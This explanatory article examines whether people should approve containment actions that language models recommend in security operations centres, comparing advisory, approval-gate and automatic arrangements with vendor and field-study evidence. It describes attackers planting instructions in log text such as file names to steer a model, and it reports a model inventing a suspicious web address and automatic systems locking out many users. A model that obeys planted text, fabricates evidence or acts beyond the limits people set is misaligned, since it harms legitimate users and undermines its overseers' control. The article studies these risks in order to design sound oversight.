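# Human approval of containment decisions made with language-model advice in security operations

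## Containment actions and the ways a person can take part in the decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Once the team believes an attacker has got in, it usually has to contain the attack. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident. Containment actions cut off access by disabling a user's account, isolating a computer (a "host") from the network, or blocking traffic to and from an address.

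Security teams now also give the evidence to large language models, which recommend in writing what to cut off. A person or software must then decide whether to follow the recommendation. A false containment is an action against a legitimate user, machine or connection, and it stops people from working. A missed containment is a failure to act against a real attack because the model or the analyst judged it harmless, and it gives the attacker more time. Practitioners disagree about how much of this decision a person must make. Much of the disagreement depends on what each action does to a system, how hard it is to undo, and when the person gets involved.

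### From alert to release

Most of what a security operations center (SOC) examines is harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches each computer for suspicious behaviour, and a central security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers and correlates logs and alerts from all sources. Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work.

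In a hypothetical case, a finance manager's account shows sign-ins from two countries within an hour during the quarterly close. Nobody could travel between them that quickly, so a detection rule for "impossible travel" raises an alert. Someone abroad may have her password, or she may have connected through her company's virtual private network (VPN). A VPN carries an employee's traffic through a server that may be in another country, and the sign-in log then records the server's location instead of hers.

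The alert first goes to triage, which Nelson and colleagues describe as a preliminary review to verify whether an incident has occurred and estimate its severity and urgency. An analyst who cannot dismiss the alert passes it on for investigation. Here, the investigator would compare the foreign address with the company's list of VPN servers, check which device was used for each sign-in, and look at what the account did next. The language model receives some or all of the same records and recommends disabling the account, isolating her laptop and blocking the foreign address.

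In the decision step, the team can accept one of the three actions and refuse the others, or hold off until someone reaches the manager by phone. Nelson and colleagues also mention teams that let an attacker continue in a controlled environment to gather evidence, and warn that the attacker may use the delay to reach other systems. In the execution step, an analyst or a program sends the commands. The last step is release, the return of access. The team can release at once after a false containment, but after a real attack it first has to remove whatever the attacker left behind. For that reason, Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a measure should last when choosing it, since some workarounds have to be removed within hours, others within two weeks, and some are permanent.

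### What the three actions do

**Disabling an account** does not immediately lock out a user who has already signed in, because the tokens issued at sign-in can still work. Microsoft explains that Entra ID, its service for managing company sign-ins, issues an access token, which gives access to a particular application and lasts one hour by default, and a refresh token, which the application uses to get the next access token. To remove someone's access, an administrator therefore disables the account, revokes the refresh tokens and disables the devices registered to that person. If the company also keeps a directory on its own servers, Microsoft advises disabling the account there too and resetting the password twice, because after a single reset, stolen copies of the old credentials can still work until the servers synchronize.

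After these steps the user can get no new tokens, but an access token already issued works until it expires. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), an instruction sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats this as unavoidable. Microsoft describes a partial remedy, continuous access evaluation, which lets administrators revoke tokens early in applications that support it. Many browser applications also issue their own session cookie, which Entra ID cannot revoke, and some never send the user back for a fresh check while the cookie is valid. An intruder can therefore keep using a payments application for some time after the account is disabled.

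If the finance manager is innocent, she loses access during the quarterly close to her mail, her files and every application that relies on the company sign-in. To undo the action, an administrator re-enables the account and any disabled devices. The revoked tokens remain invalid, but she gets new ones by signing in again, with a new password if the team reset the old one. MITRE's *Evict*, part of a catalogue of defensive techniques, separates temporary account locking from credential revocation, which permanently deletes a set of credentials. The two are easy to confuse when a recommendation uses only the phrase "revoking access".

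**Isolating a host** cuts a computer's network connections while leaving it switched on. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, its Defender for Endpoint product disconnects the machine from everything except the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. The attacker can no longer control the machine or move from it to others. However, CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) notes that automated actions that need no live contact with the attacker may still occur, so malicious software already on the disk may keep running.

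The user of an isolated Windows machine sees a notice and can do little beyond working on local files. Administrators can choose a selective setting that keeps Outlook and Teams running, though Microsoft says this covers only the classic versions. In *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation*, a post on Microsoft's product blog, amibarayev (2025) announced exclusions for chosen processes and network addresses. Isolating a server can affect many people, because if it hosts virtual machines through Microsoft's Hyper-V, the traffic of every one of them is blocked. CISA therefore tells responders to find out what a machine does and who owns it before they isolate it.

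A person normally releases a device by clicking a button. Software can also do it through Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API*, which allows up to 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. This matters if a bad rule has isolated half the company's devices. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN cannot reach the Defender service once it is isolated, so it presumably cannot receive the release command either. In the running example, the VPN that would clear the finance manager could also make her laptop harder to recover. Microsoft provides a script that forces the release of a device that has stopped responding, but it works only on certain versions of Windows, only for that device, and only for three days.

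**Blocking network traffic** affects everyone who uses the blocked address. MITRE's *Filter Network Traffic* describes the basic technique, which is to filter incoming or outgoing traffic with network appliances. The team typically adds an internet address or domain name to a list on the firewall or on the proxy through which staff reach the web. The list only stops traffic that passes through that device, so a block on the office firewall would not stop someone abroad from signing in directly to a cloud service. In the finance manager's case, the team would have to block the address in the cloud service's own sign-in rules.

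If the foreign address belongs to the company's own VPN, blocking it there locks out every colleague who uses the same server. Blocking an address at a large hosting company causes a similar problem, since unrelated customers may share it. In November 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) posted guidance for internet providers and network defenders to weigh such risks before acting, to avoid unduly affecting legitimate infrastructure. Undoing a block means deleting an entry from a list, but discovering the mistake may take longer, because the people affected see only a page that fails to load.

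All three actions are therefore quick to undo technically, but their effects on the business are harder to reverse. If the finance manager is locked out of her account for the afternoon before a filing deadline, she loses that working time, even though an administrator can restore her access in a minute.

### Who decides and who acts

People who say that a human should stay "in the loop" often don't specify which part of the loop they mean. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a person and a machine into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In a SOC, gathering logs is acquisition, and concluding that two sign-ins do not fit together is analysis. Choosing to disable the account is the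 decision, and sending the command is the action.

One ten-step scale describes how a human and a computer can share the choice of action. At step 4 the computer suggests one option. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at step 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at step 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. At step 10 it acts and ignores the human. The four arrangements organisations can choose for containment fall at different points on this scale.

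| Arrangement | What the software does | What the person does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only (step 4) | Reads evidence and recommends, with no permission to change any system | Decides and carries out the action | The account stays open |
| Approval gate (step 5) | Recommends and prepares the action | A named person approves or refuses it | The account stays open |
| Contain first, review after (step 7) | Decides and acts within limits that people set beforehand | Checks the action later and can reverse it | The account stays disabled, unless a timer releases it |
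| Full autonomy (steps 8 to 10) | Decides, acts and handles the release | Sets up the system but does not routinely check cases | The account stays disabled until the software releases it |

The last column shows what happens when nobody answers a message, as may be the case at three in the morning. Under advice only or an approval gate, whoever is using the account can carry on. Under contain first, review after, the account is already contained, which helps the defender but leaves an innocent finance manager waiting until someone looks at her case.

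An advice-only system and an approval gate can look alike to the analyst, but they differ in permissions. An advisory model has no credentials that could disable anything, so even if it is badly mistaken or manipulated, it can only produce text. With an approval gate, the command is already prepared and runs with one click. This saves time, but the analyst no longer opens the account's page, where they might have noticed something.

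Microsoft's account of an attack on the direct-selling company QNET gives a worked example of containing first. Defender raised its first high-severity alerts at 09:23:20, selected isolation at 09:25:02 and had the computer off the network at 09:25:28. The process took 128 seconds, including 102 to reach the decision. An analyst then took over the isolated machine, with a log of what the software had done and an automatic release in case the isolation lasted too long. The figures are Microsoft's own. Microsoft describes the system as AI-driven correlation of signals, which differs from a language model's written advice, but the division of labour would be the same with either.

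Reviewing actions afterwards differs from full autonomy only if someone does the review. If a company's policy promises to check each action but no analyst has time to do so, the company is running full autonomy.

An organisation can also mix arrangements. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment actions, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, while still letting staff choose and perform actions by hand. All four arrangements allow heavy automation of the two earlier stages. An analyst who approves an isolation after reading only the model's summary still makes the decision, but relies on the model for the analysis behind it.

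### A playbook's rule and a model's advice

Automated containment is older than language models. SOCs have long used playbooks, written sequences of conditions and steps that software can run by itself. In *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a published set of example rules, disabling an account requires both behaviour that departs from the user's normal pattern and several high-confidence alerts on the account, one of which may be for impossible travel. Critical service accounts are normally exempt. Disabling an account with administrator rights requires a person's approval, and disabling the account of an executive on a protected list requires explicit approval from senior staff. Under the same rules, isolating a computer requires a high-confidence alert from the machine itself, such as confirmed ransomware, and a poor record in a threat-intelligence database for the file or sites involved.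 The rules never isolate servers on a do-not-isolate list automatically, and for production machines they create a task for an analyst to approve.

These rules would not trigger any action against the finance manager based on the two sign-ins alone. Her single impossible-travel alert falls short of the several required, and nothing about the sign-ins shows malware on her laptop. The foreign address would qualify for a block only if it already had a bad reputation or if several of the company's machines were contacting it suspiciously. The language model recommended all three actions based on the same facts.

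That does not make the playbook more reliable. If a thief has her password, the playbook has just missed the theft. Its rules for disabling accounts also don't cover VPN records, whereas a model with access to those records can use them, along with a travel booking or a note in an old ticket that nobody thought to turn into a rule. This breadth is the main attraction of language-model advice. Ndichu and colleagues list its uses as including incident summaries, playbook drafting and conversational help with investigations.

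A language model is less predictable than a playbook. Anyone can read a playbook beforehand to see when it will disable an account, and the same inputs always give the same result. A model may give different recommendations on two readings of the same case. It can also state a fact that appears nowhere in the logs, and an attacker can steer it by planting text in an email or a file name. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that evaluations of such tools measure, among other things, invented content and resistance to planted instructions. When a playbook fails, somebody can usually find the fault in the rule afterwards. A model's mistaken recommendation comes with a fluent explanation, which the analyst has to judge as well as the evidence.

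The human risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate independent checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, an analyst disables the finance manager's account on the model's advice, even though the VPN log shows that she connected through the company's own server. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not flag a problem. Suppose a thief did sign in to the manager's account, but the model attributed the sign-in to the VPN. The analyst closes the case without opening the VPN log, which would have shown that the manager did not connect that day. Experimenters can measure both kinds of error by planting advice they know to be wrong, but in daily work omissions are much harder to notice because nobody has a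 reason to revisit a closed case.

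## The case for keeping the model advisory

The most cautious arrangement leaves both the decision and the action to a person. Its supporters usually accept that a language model can speed up an investigation. They want it to collect and explain the evidence, but they object to giving it any power to act on its conclusions.

### A strict test

Almost any product with a person somewhere in the process could be called advisory, so a strict test helps. A model is advisory-only if it has no permission to change a system and nothing happens unless a person acts. An administrator can check the first condition by listing the accounts and functions available to the model. The second condition holds if, with no analysts on duty, recommendations would accumulate and nobody would lose access to anything.

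Suppose the finance manager's case reaches the analyst with an "Accept" button that disables the manager's account. The button meets the second condition because nothing happens until the analyst clicks it. But the command is ready to run, and the product can send it. If the product uses its own service account, only the interface separates the model's recommendation from a disabled account, and a software fault or a changed setting could remove that separation. Even if the command runs under the analyst's own login, the analyst is approving a prepared action, so this is an approval gate. An advisory version of the button would open the account's page in the company directory and leave the rest to the analyst.

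A product could also disable the account unless the analyst objects within ten minutes. This fails both conditions, because the software needs permission to disable accounts when the time runs out, and it treats silence as consent. If nobody is at the desk, the result is the same as under "contain first, review after", but ten minutes later.

Advice to close an alert as harmless is the most awkward case for the test. If the model can close the ticket itself, the arrangement fails, because the ticketing system counts as a system and closing a ticket removes the case from the queue. If the analyst closes it, the arrangement passes, but the second condition then gives no protection. Having nothing happen by default is useful when the model wrongly recommends disabling an account, but it benefits the thief when the model wrongly calls a theft harmless. The test therefore limits false containment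 much better than missed containment.

### Four premises

The argument for keeping the model advisory has four premises: the model lacks business context, attackers can influence the evidence it reads, a person must be accountable for the result, and a read-only model's mistakes do little harm. These premises vary in strength, and some support a slightly different conclusion from the one their defenders draw.

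A model that reads only security records lacks information about what is normal for the company. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed a SOC manager whose model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, met the same problem with an assistant they built to investigate alerts in a university SOC. The assistant could not resolve 15 alerts for Cloudflare tunnels, a service that makes an internal machine reachable from outside and that attackers sometimes abuse. Analysts closed all 15 as harmless because they knew that students routinely set up such tunnels.

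This gap can shrink. About half of the practitioners who spoke to Thurner and colleagues blamed unreliable output on poor context, and some said their own SOCs failed to give the model the right data. At the university, one analyst told the assistant that nothing ending in the university's own domain was malicious, though that instruction would also cover a university server that an attacker had taken over. Human analysts may lack context too, especially at an outside provider that watches many companies. So the premise is a good reason to restrict a model with poor access to company records, but it gets weaker as that access improves.

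Attackers can write some of the text in a security log, and may use it to manipulate a language model that reads the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of file names in cloud storage, which anyone writing or requesting a file can choose, and argues that a log is untrusted input when a language model reads it. It is unclear how often such manipulation works. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that planted instructions rarely changed two models' verdicts, but calls such fixed strings a weak test.

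Withholding permissions limits the damage a successful manipulation can do, since a manipulated model with administrative permissions might lock the defenders out of their own accounts. But an intruder who wants to stay hidden would rather have the model report that nothing is wrong, which requires no permissions. The defence against this kind of manipulation is for an analyst to check the original records.

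If a company loses its data to ransomware because of a model's mistake, someone has to answer for it. A chief information security officer (CISO) asked Thurner and colleagues whether that would be the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor, and said of the customers, "They want accountability." Banstola and colleagues assume that the analyst who closes a ticket is responsible, even if the model supplied wrong information.

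This shows that a person must answer for the outcome, but not that they must decide each case. A manager can answer for an automatic rule they approved in advance, as managers already do for playbooks. Putting an analyst's name on each decision also does little good if the analyst had no time to examine the evidence.

Keeping the model advisory limits the harm from its mistakes. The assistant in the university SOC could retrieve tickets, search logs and look up the reputation of addresses through a fixed set of read-only functions. It could not close a ticket or disable an account. A failed run, as Banstola and colleagues note, wastes an investigation but leaves every system as it was.

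An advisory model can't disable an account itself, but its mistakes can still do harm when an analyst believes them. If the model wrongly describes a real theft as harmless, the analyst may not contain it. If the model invents evidence of theft and the analyst disables a finance manager's account by hand, she loses her afternoon just as if the software had done it. Read-only access can also expose secrets. A red teamer, who attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, told Thurner and colleagues about a misconfigured Copilot assistant that gave access to the salaries of all employees.

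The premises about attackers and about mistakes that do little harm therefore make a strong case for withholding permissions from the model, because they hold even if the analyst is careless, at least for the damage a model could do by itself. Showing that human decisions will also be better requires the further premise that analysts check the advice they receive.

### What practitioners say they want

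Practitioners tend to prefer assistance to automation. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues spoke to 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, security engineers, red teamers, SOC managers and CISOs. All 25 had used language models before. Each participant listed possible uses, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, and drew a workflow and then had to argue against it. They rated summarising and report writing as both useful and feasible, and incident analysis as much less feasible. For triage, a majority clearly preferred assistance, and most wanted a person to verify output before it took effect.

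The interviewers then asked about five risks: invented content, bias, declining performance over time, leaked data and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it could lead analysts to miss an attack. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said one CISO, contrasting this worry with the false alarms that SOC staff have complained about for years.

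Participants traced over-reliance to seven human factors. Analysts with little expertise trust the model's suggestions more than their senior colleagues do. Constant use weakens analysts' ability to check independently, and as their trust grows, they gradually start accepting output without question. Under time pressure, they use the model's answer as a shortcut, and burnout and fatigue leave them with less energy to evaluate it. The model can also give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. People who share a decision with a machine feel less accountable for it.

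All seven can operate even when the model has no permissions. A tired analyst may accept a persuasive paragraph as easily as a prepared command, and a few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Some practitioners thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought the tools helped junior staff most, so the people who benefit most may not be able to catch the errors reliably.

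A majority of interview participants wanted models to err towards raising the alarm and leave the final check to people. This fits the advisory view, but more warnings mean more checking, which adds to the time pressure that participants blamed for over-reliance. The interviews did not resolve this problem.

Not everyone wanted to keep the model advisory. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification, since an administrator can unlock a mistakenly locked account the next day. Another analyst considered automated actions too risky. The CISOs were more inclined to automate because there were so many alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language-model application that automates parts of incident response, including the triage of impossible-travel alerts like the finance manager's. The dissent matters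 because the dissenters do this work or are responsible for it, and because the two camps disagree mainly about which mistake does more harm.

These interviews record opinions and some experience, not measurements of how well any model performs. People interested in language models may have been more willing to volunteer, and most participants came from Western Europe. Over-reliance received the top rating among only five options that the interviewers presented, although participants had raised many concerns before they saw the list. The peer reviewers added that the study labels a finding as based on experience if even one participant had experienced it. The interviews are good evidence of what worries practitioners but weaker evidence of how often those problems occur.

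### What analysts do with the advice

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Nearly a third of the queries concerned commands, typically asking what a given command does. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code, scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a verdict, and just seven analysts sent them.

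Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and context to a ready-made judgement. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, also describes the model as leaving judgement calls to human experts. This is the best available support for the idea that an advisory role suits how analysts like to work.

However, the 4% may reflect what the tool could answer as much as what the analysts wanted from it. They opened GPT-4 in a browser, with no connection to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred them from pasting in confidential data. Asking such a model whether the finance manager's account is under attack would have made little sense, since it had access to neither her sign-ins nor the VPN records.

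An analyst who asks only what a command does may still receive a judgement and be influenced by it. When analysts asked about a command, the model often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risk and recommended next steps. Singh and colleagues studied the questions closely but used the answers only for context. They had no data on whether the answers were correct or whether decisions got better or faster.

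The university assistant had far more access. During 14 months of fieldwork, two doctoral researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts in the SOC and designed the assistant from that experience. It ran on models hosted inside the university, searched the same sources that an analyst would, and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. For the last four months, the more experienced of the other analysts could choose to use it on real tickets. To see what happened to its advice, Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. Three of those analysts handled 100 of the tickets.

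The analysts reused text from the draft on 98 of the 108 tickets, or 91%. They tended to take a draft nearly whole or write their own report from scratch. But they were more selective about the model's judgement:

| What the analyst kept from the draft | Tickets out of 108 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict (harmless, uncertain or malicious) | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |

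On the other 34 tickets, the analysts deleted the proposed action and recommended doing nothing. In at least two of these cases, somebody had already taken the action. The researchers found no ticket on which an analyst added an action or made one stronger. The assistant labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless.

These numbers show that the analysts did not copy everything. They also did their own work, since 51 of the filed reports contained at least one image the assistant had not captured. The three most active users estimated that the assistant saved them between a third and a half of their time per ticket, and one said this left more time for analysis. A model can evidently be useful without permission to act.

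The reuse rate does not show whether the analysts' trust was justified. An analyst may reuse a draft after checking that it is correct, or may reuse a correct or incorrect draft without checking it, and the rate counts all three cases the same way. Separating them requires independent records of whether each draft was correct and whether the analyst checked it, and the study has neither. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, because they had read the assistant's reasoning before reaching their own conclusions.

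The edits are just as hard to interpret. On 26 tickets, the analyst removed the assistant's stated uncertainty and marked the alert harmless. Local knowledge plausibly justified this for the Cloudflare tunnels. On another ticket the same edit could hide a missed attack, and nobody reinvestigated the tickets to check. Because most alerts are harmless, an analyst could close nearly everything as harmless for months without an obvious failure. Measuring how much wrong advice analysts accept would take a controlled experiment.

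Screenshots did make the assistant's results easier to check. Analysts were reluctant to rely on the first version, which reported its lookup results as text. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each source's page, so analysts could see that a result was real without repeating the search. Use rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, although the researchers also revised the report layout and shift patterns affected the numbers. Only three of the 108 tickets predate the screenshots, too few to reliably compare how much text the analysts reused before and after the change.

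A screenshot can prove that a lookup took place without showing that the model looked in the right places. In the finance manager's case, a genuine screenshot of the foreign address's clean reputation would not show whether anyone had opened the VPN log. Making a report easier to verify may therefore lead people to trust all of it more when they have confirmed only part of it.

### When advice becomes the decision

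The main objection to the advisory view is that an analyst who accepts every recommendation has handed over the decision, even if the system still requires their approval. A SOC manager described to Thurner and colleagues how this might happen. People use the model, it works, and one day "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again, and the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone agreeing to it. The manager was describing a fear, not an event, but each step is plausible.

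The university study contains some of the early signs. Towards the end, one of its heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the assistant's name). On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analysts sent no further message after starting the run. They may still have checked the results, since they could follow each step on screen and search the sources themselves. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) also reports that staff in a company SOC moved from scepticism to sustained use over six months. Designers of such tools hope for sustained use, but the SOC manager expected reviews to lapse under those conditions.

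Banstola and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing out that analysts changed verdicts, removed recommendations and caught mistakes. On one ticket, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. An analyst asked where it came from and found that the assistant had invented it. This was a success, but one case cannot establish how often analysts catch such errors. The conditions also favoured caution. The SOC had not officially approved the assistant, so analysts used it at their own risk, and managers had restricted it to experienced staff. The researchers wonder how trust would change once management formally adopted such a tool.

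On present evidence, the objection holds against the claim that advisory-only status keeps people in charge of the decision, but not against limiting the model's permissions. Even if an analyst accepts everything without reading it, the model still cannot disable an account, and an attacker who manipulates it still needs a person to carry out each step. If a faulty model recommends isolating 500 laptops, staff have a long list to work through, and someone may well question it before finishing. If nobody is on duty, nobody acts on the advice, so no legitimate user loses access. The system's log also records which employee took each action.

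An approval log does not show what the analyst read beforehand. Keeping the model advisory does not guarantee that the analyst looked at the original evidence, understood it, or had enough time to disagree. Nor does it guarantee that the model's permissions will stay as they are. Once analysts accept almost everything the model recommends, the manual step looks like pure delay, and a manager under pressure to work faster has a reason to remove it. The manager might be tempted to cite how often analysts reuse the model's advice, even though a high rate does not show whether anyone checked the advice.

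The guarantee is weakest when the model advises doing nothing. If an analyst closes the alert on a real theft because the model attributed it to the VPN, the thief still has access to the account. The arrangement has still passed the strict test, since the model held no permissions and a person made the final decision.

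## The case for containing first and reviewing afterwards

Automatic containment would not have stopped that thief either, because software that attributes the activity to the VPN would not trigger it. It addresses a different failure, in which the software correctly recognises a theft at three on a Saturday morning but its recommendation sits in a queue until Monday. Supporters of containing first want the software to act at once, on evidence and within limits that people agreed beforehand, with the review afterwards.

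### Deciding before the attack

Supporters argue that an intruder can do serious damage before a reviewer opens the case, and that few analysts work at night or at weekends. They add that an administrator can restore an account, but nobody can recall stolen data. They also have a point that setting limits on containment in advance can lead to better decisions, because people can consult the head of finance and test the limits on old cases during working hours. An analyst who gets an approval request at three in the morning can't do this.

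*The Agentic SOC*, a product announcement from the security company SentinelOne, claims that staffing coverage drops on nights and weekends and during surges. The claim is plausible but poorly documented. The announcement gives no figures, and SentinelOne sells a product meant to solve the problem. An organisation can check its own rota for these gaps instead.

Thin staffing also weakens the argument that containment can be reversed, because a company with nobody on duty to approve a containment has nobody to lift a mistaken one. Supporters can reply that the finance manager is probably asleep at three in the morning, so a wrong lockout would barely affect her before breakfast, while a real thief would use those hours. This reply is weaker during the quarterly close, when she may be working on a Saturday night, or in a company with staff in many time zones.

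### From trigger to release in three products

Blackpoint Cyber, which provides security monitoring to firms that run computer systems for many smaller clients, released an agent in July that contains Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by itself. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), a machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. The agent then looks for patterns such as suspicious logins and suspicious inbox rules, which an intruder can use to hide or forward mail. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and logs its reasoning. Otherwise it sends the case and its reasoning to a human analyst.

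According to Blackpoint Cyber's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*, the company's analysts set the thresholds and the permitted actions, and an analyst is available by phone after the agent acts. The page does not describe a routine check of every containment or a procedure for restoring access to the account. If analysts review a containment only when a customer calls with a question, the agent has almost full autonomy over the accounts of customers who don't call.

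SentinelOne's Purple AI depends much more openly on language models. It draws on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and SentinelOne's own models. An investigation starts when the company's endpoint software flags an alert as critical and malicious. Purple AI then collects evidence, builds a timeline and gives a verdict of true positive, false positive or unknown. When it opened the feature to all customers in June 2026, SentinelOne said the verdict can trigger a response under the customer's policy or prompt an analyst with recommended actions.

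Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports that the company went further in August, announcing automated workflows in which a language model can read the findings, choose what to do next and call response blocks that the customer's team has built. The team decides where the model acts alone and where it waits for sign-off, so one customer could require approval before Purple AI acts and another could let it contain first. SentinelOne expected to release these features later that quarter.

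Microsoft says its automatic attack disruption system works in three stages. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and applications into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and contains it. The system can disable an account in the company directory, or "contain" the user, which blocks the account on protected computers but leaves it enabled in the directory. It can also isolate a workstation, though this feature is still in preview. A reviewer sees a yellow banner on the incident page and a record in the Action center console. In the last step, described in Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the reviewer clicks to release the device or enable the user.

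The Microsoft system combines small language models with graph models, decision trees and other neural networks, and Microsoft does not explain how much the language models contribute. The system's record is therefore weak evidence about a general-purpose language model that reads a case and recommends isolation.

| System | What makes the judgement | Who sets the limits | Accuracy figure offered |
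|---|---|---|---|
| Blackpoint Cyber | Machine learning; the company does not specify whether the agent uses a language model | Blackpoint's analysts | None |
| SentinelOne | Language models, after other software flags the alert | The customer | None |
| Microsoft | Several kinds of model, including small language models | Microsoft sets the detectors; the customer can exclude users, devices and addresses | Detector precision of 99% or higher |

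None of these figures is a false-containment rate, though Microsoft's precision figure comes closest. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real, so at exactly 99%, ten of every thousand alarms would be false. But one alarm can lead to several containments, and the figure does not show how many legitimate users lost access. Microsoft also sorts real alarms from false ones partly with machine-learning outputs, so the measurement depends in part on the same kind of software it measures. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, an unsigned analysis by a practitioner on trackr.live, similarly notes that 99% is a target for detectors and that Microsoft has published no false-positive rate for the deployed system.

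The other two vendors mostly advertise speed and volume. Blackpoint claims containment in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds. It also claims a 98% cut in processing time, which it labels "early results". It reports that the model ran alongside its analysts until the two consistently agreed, but a model that agrees with the analysts would also repeat any mistakes they share. Blackpoint also described the training data in two different ways on the same day in July, as nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in one announcement and as millions of accounts and thousands of breaches in the other. SentinelOne counts more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, which shows that customers use the product but not how often its verdicts are right.

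### Whether advance limits amount to human control

All three vendors describe their systems as under human control. The claim is easiest to accept when the person who sets a limit can predict its effect. Velisaris, in *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, gives the example of a playbook that quarantines a machine if it isn't a server and is running recognised malicious activity. Whoever approves that rule knows that it will not take a server offline. The rule also cannot run on a machine that the company has not identified.

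Velisaris, who works at IBM, regards that restriction as a problem to solve. When IBM's system lacks information about a machine, it uses the machine's name and place on the network to classify it as a probable workstation, then proceeds. The written rule still exempts servers, but in practice it now exempts the machines that the software classifies as servers. A badly named server could therefore lose its protection without any change to the rule.

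SentinelOne's sales argument contains the same tension. The company criticises playbooks as fixed decision trees and offers a model that picks the next step based on what it has just found. This is attractive because the model can handle cases nobody foresaw, but it also means that nobody decided beforehand what should happen in them. Someone who signs a policy of "isolate whenever the verdict is true positive" authorises the model's judgement in general, with little idea which laptops will go offline.

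Limits set in advance can still give people control over the worst outcome. A team can restrict the model to certain actions on certain machines and accounts, whatever its reasoning. Since the team cannot predict that reasoning, it should ask whether it would tolerate each action against any of those machines or accounts, at any hour, for a bad reason. Many companies could tolerate the isolation of an ordinary office laptop overnight, but far fewer would accept the finance manager's account being disabled on the last day of the quarter. People control the policy this way, but the model still decides each case until someone reviews it.

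It also matters whether the people whose work containment disrupts set the limits, or even know about them. Blackpoint's customers rely on limits that Blackpoint's analysts chose. Microsoft's customers can exempt particular users and devices, although Microsoft advises against it because exemptions weaken protection. The trackr.live analysis recommends drawing up the list of exemptions with the business side, since security staff alone cannot judge who could tolerate a mistake.

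Settings can also be misleading. According to Microsoft, attack disruption runs without manual approval even on device groups set to "semi automation", a level that an administrator might reasonably take to mean that a person approves each step. Only the "no automated response" level exempts a group. The isolation preview is also on by default for eligible customers, according to trackr.live. A company that never opened the settings page has not meaningfully authorised the feature.

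### When one mistake repeats

An analyst who misjudges the finance manager's sign-in locks out one person, but a containment system can repeat the same mistake across many accounts. If the company moves its VPN to a new server abroad on a Friday evening and nobody updates the system, everyone who connects that weekend will appear to be signing in from the wrong country, and the system could disable all their accounts.

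In April 2025, a Microsoft feature called MACE Credential Revocation caused a similar problem. Ulrich (2025), on the SANS Internet Storm Center's podcast, described it as locking accounts whose credentials had turned up in earlier breaches. It began flagging legitimate users, and administrators at many organisations found accounts locked. Microsoft blamed internal errors in how it logged sign-in tokens, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. Some of the affected accounts had passwords that their owners used nowhere else, which made a leak unlikely.

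The feature was separate from attack disruption, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model was involved. The case still shows how many people one faulty judgement can affect. Supporters of automation can reply, in part, that a mistake with a single cause can have a single fix, whereas fifty analysts who each misread a log need fifty corrections. Reversal was manageable for at least one victim. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand account by someone who lost access on a Saturday morning, suspected a false positive, and recommended a password change as the easiest way to clear the block. That writer knew where to look in the administration pages, but most locked-out employees would have to find someone who does.

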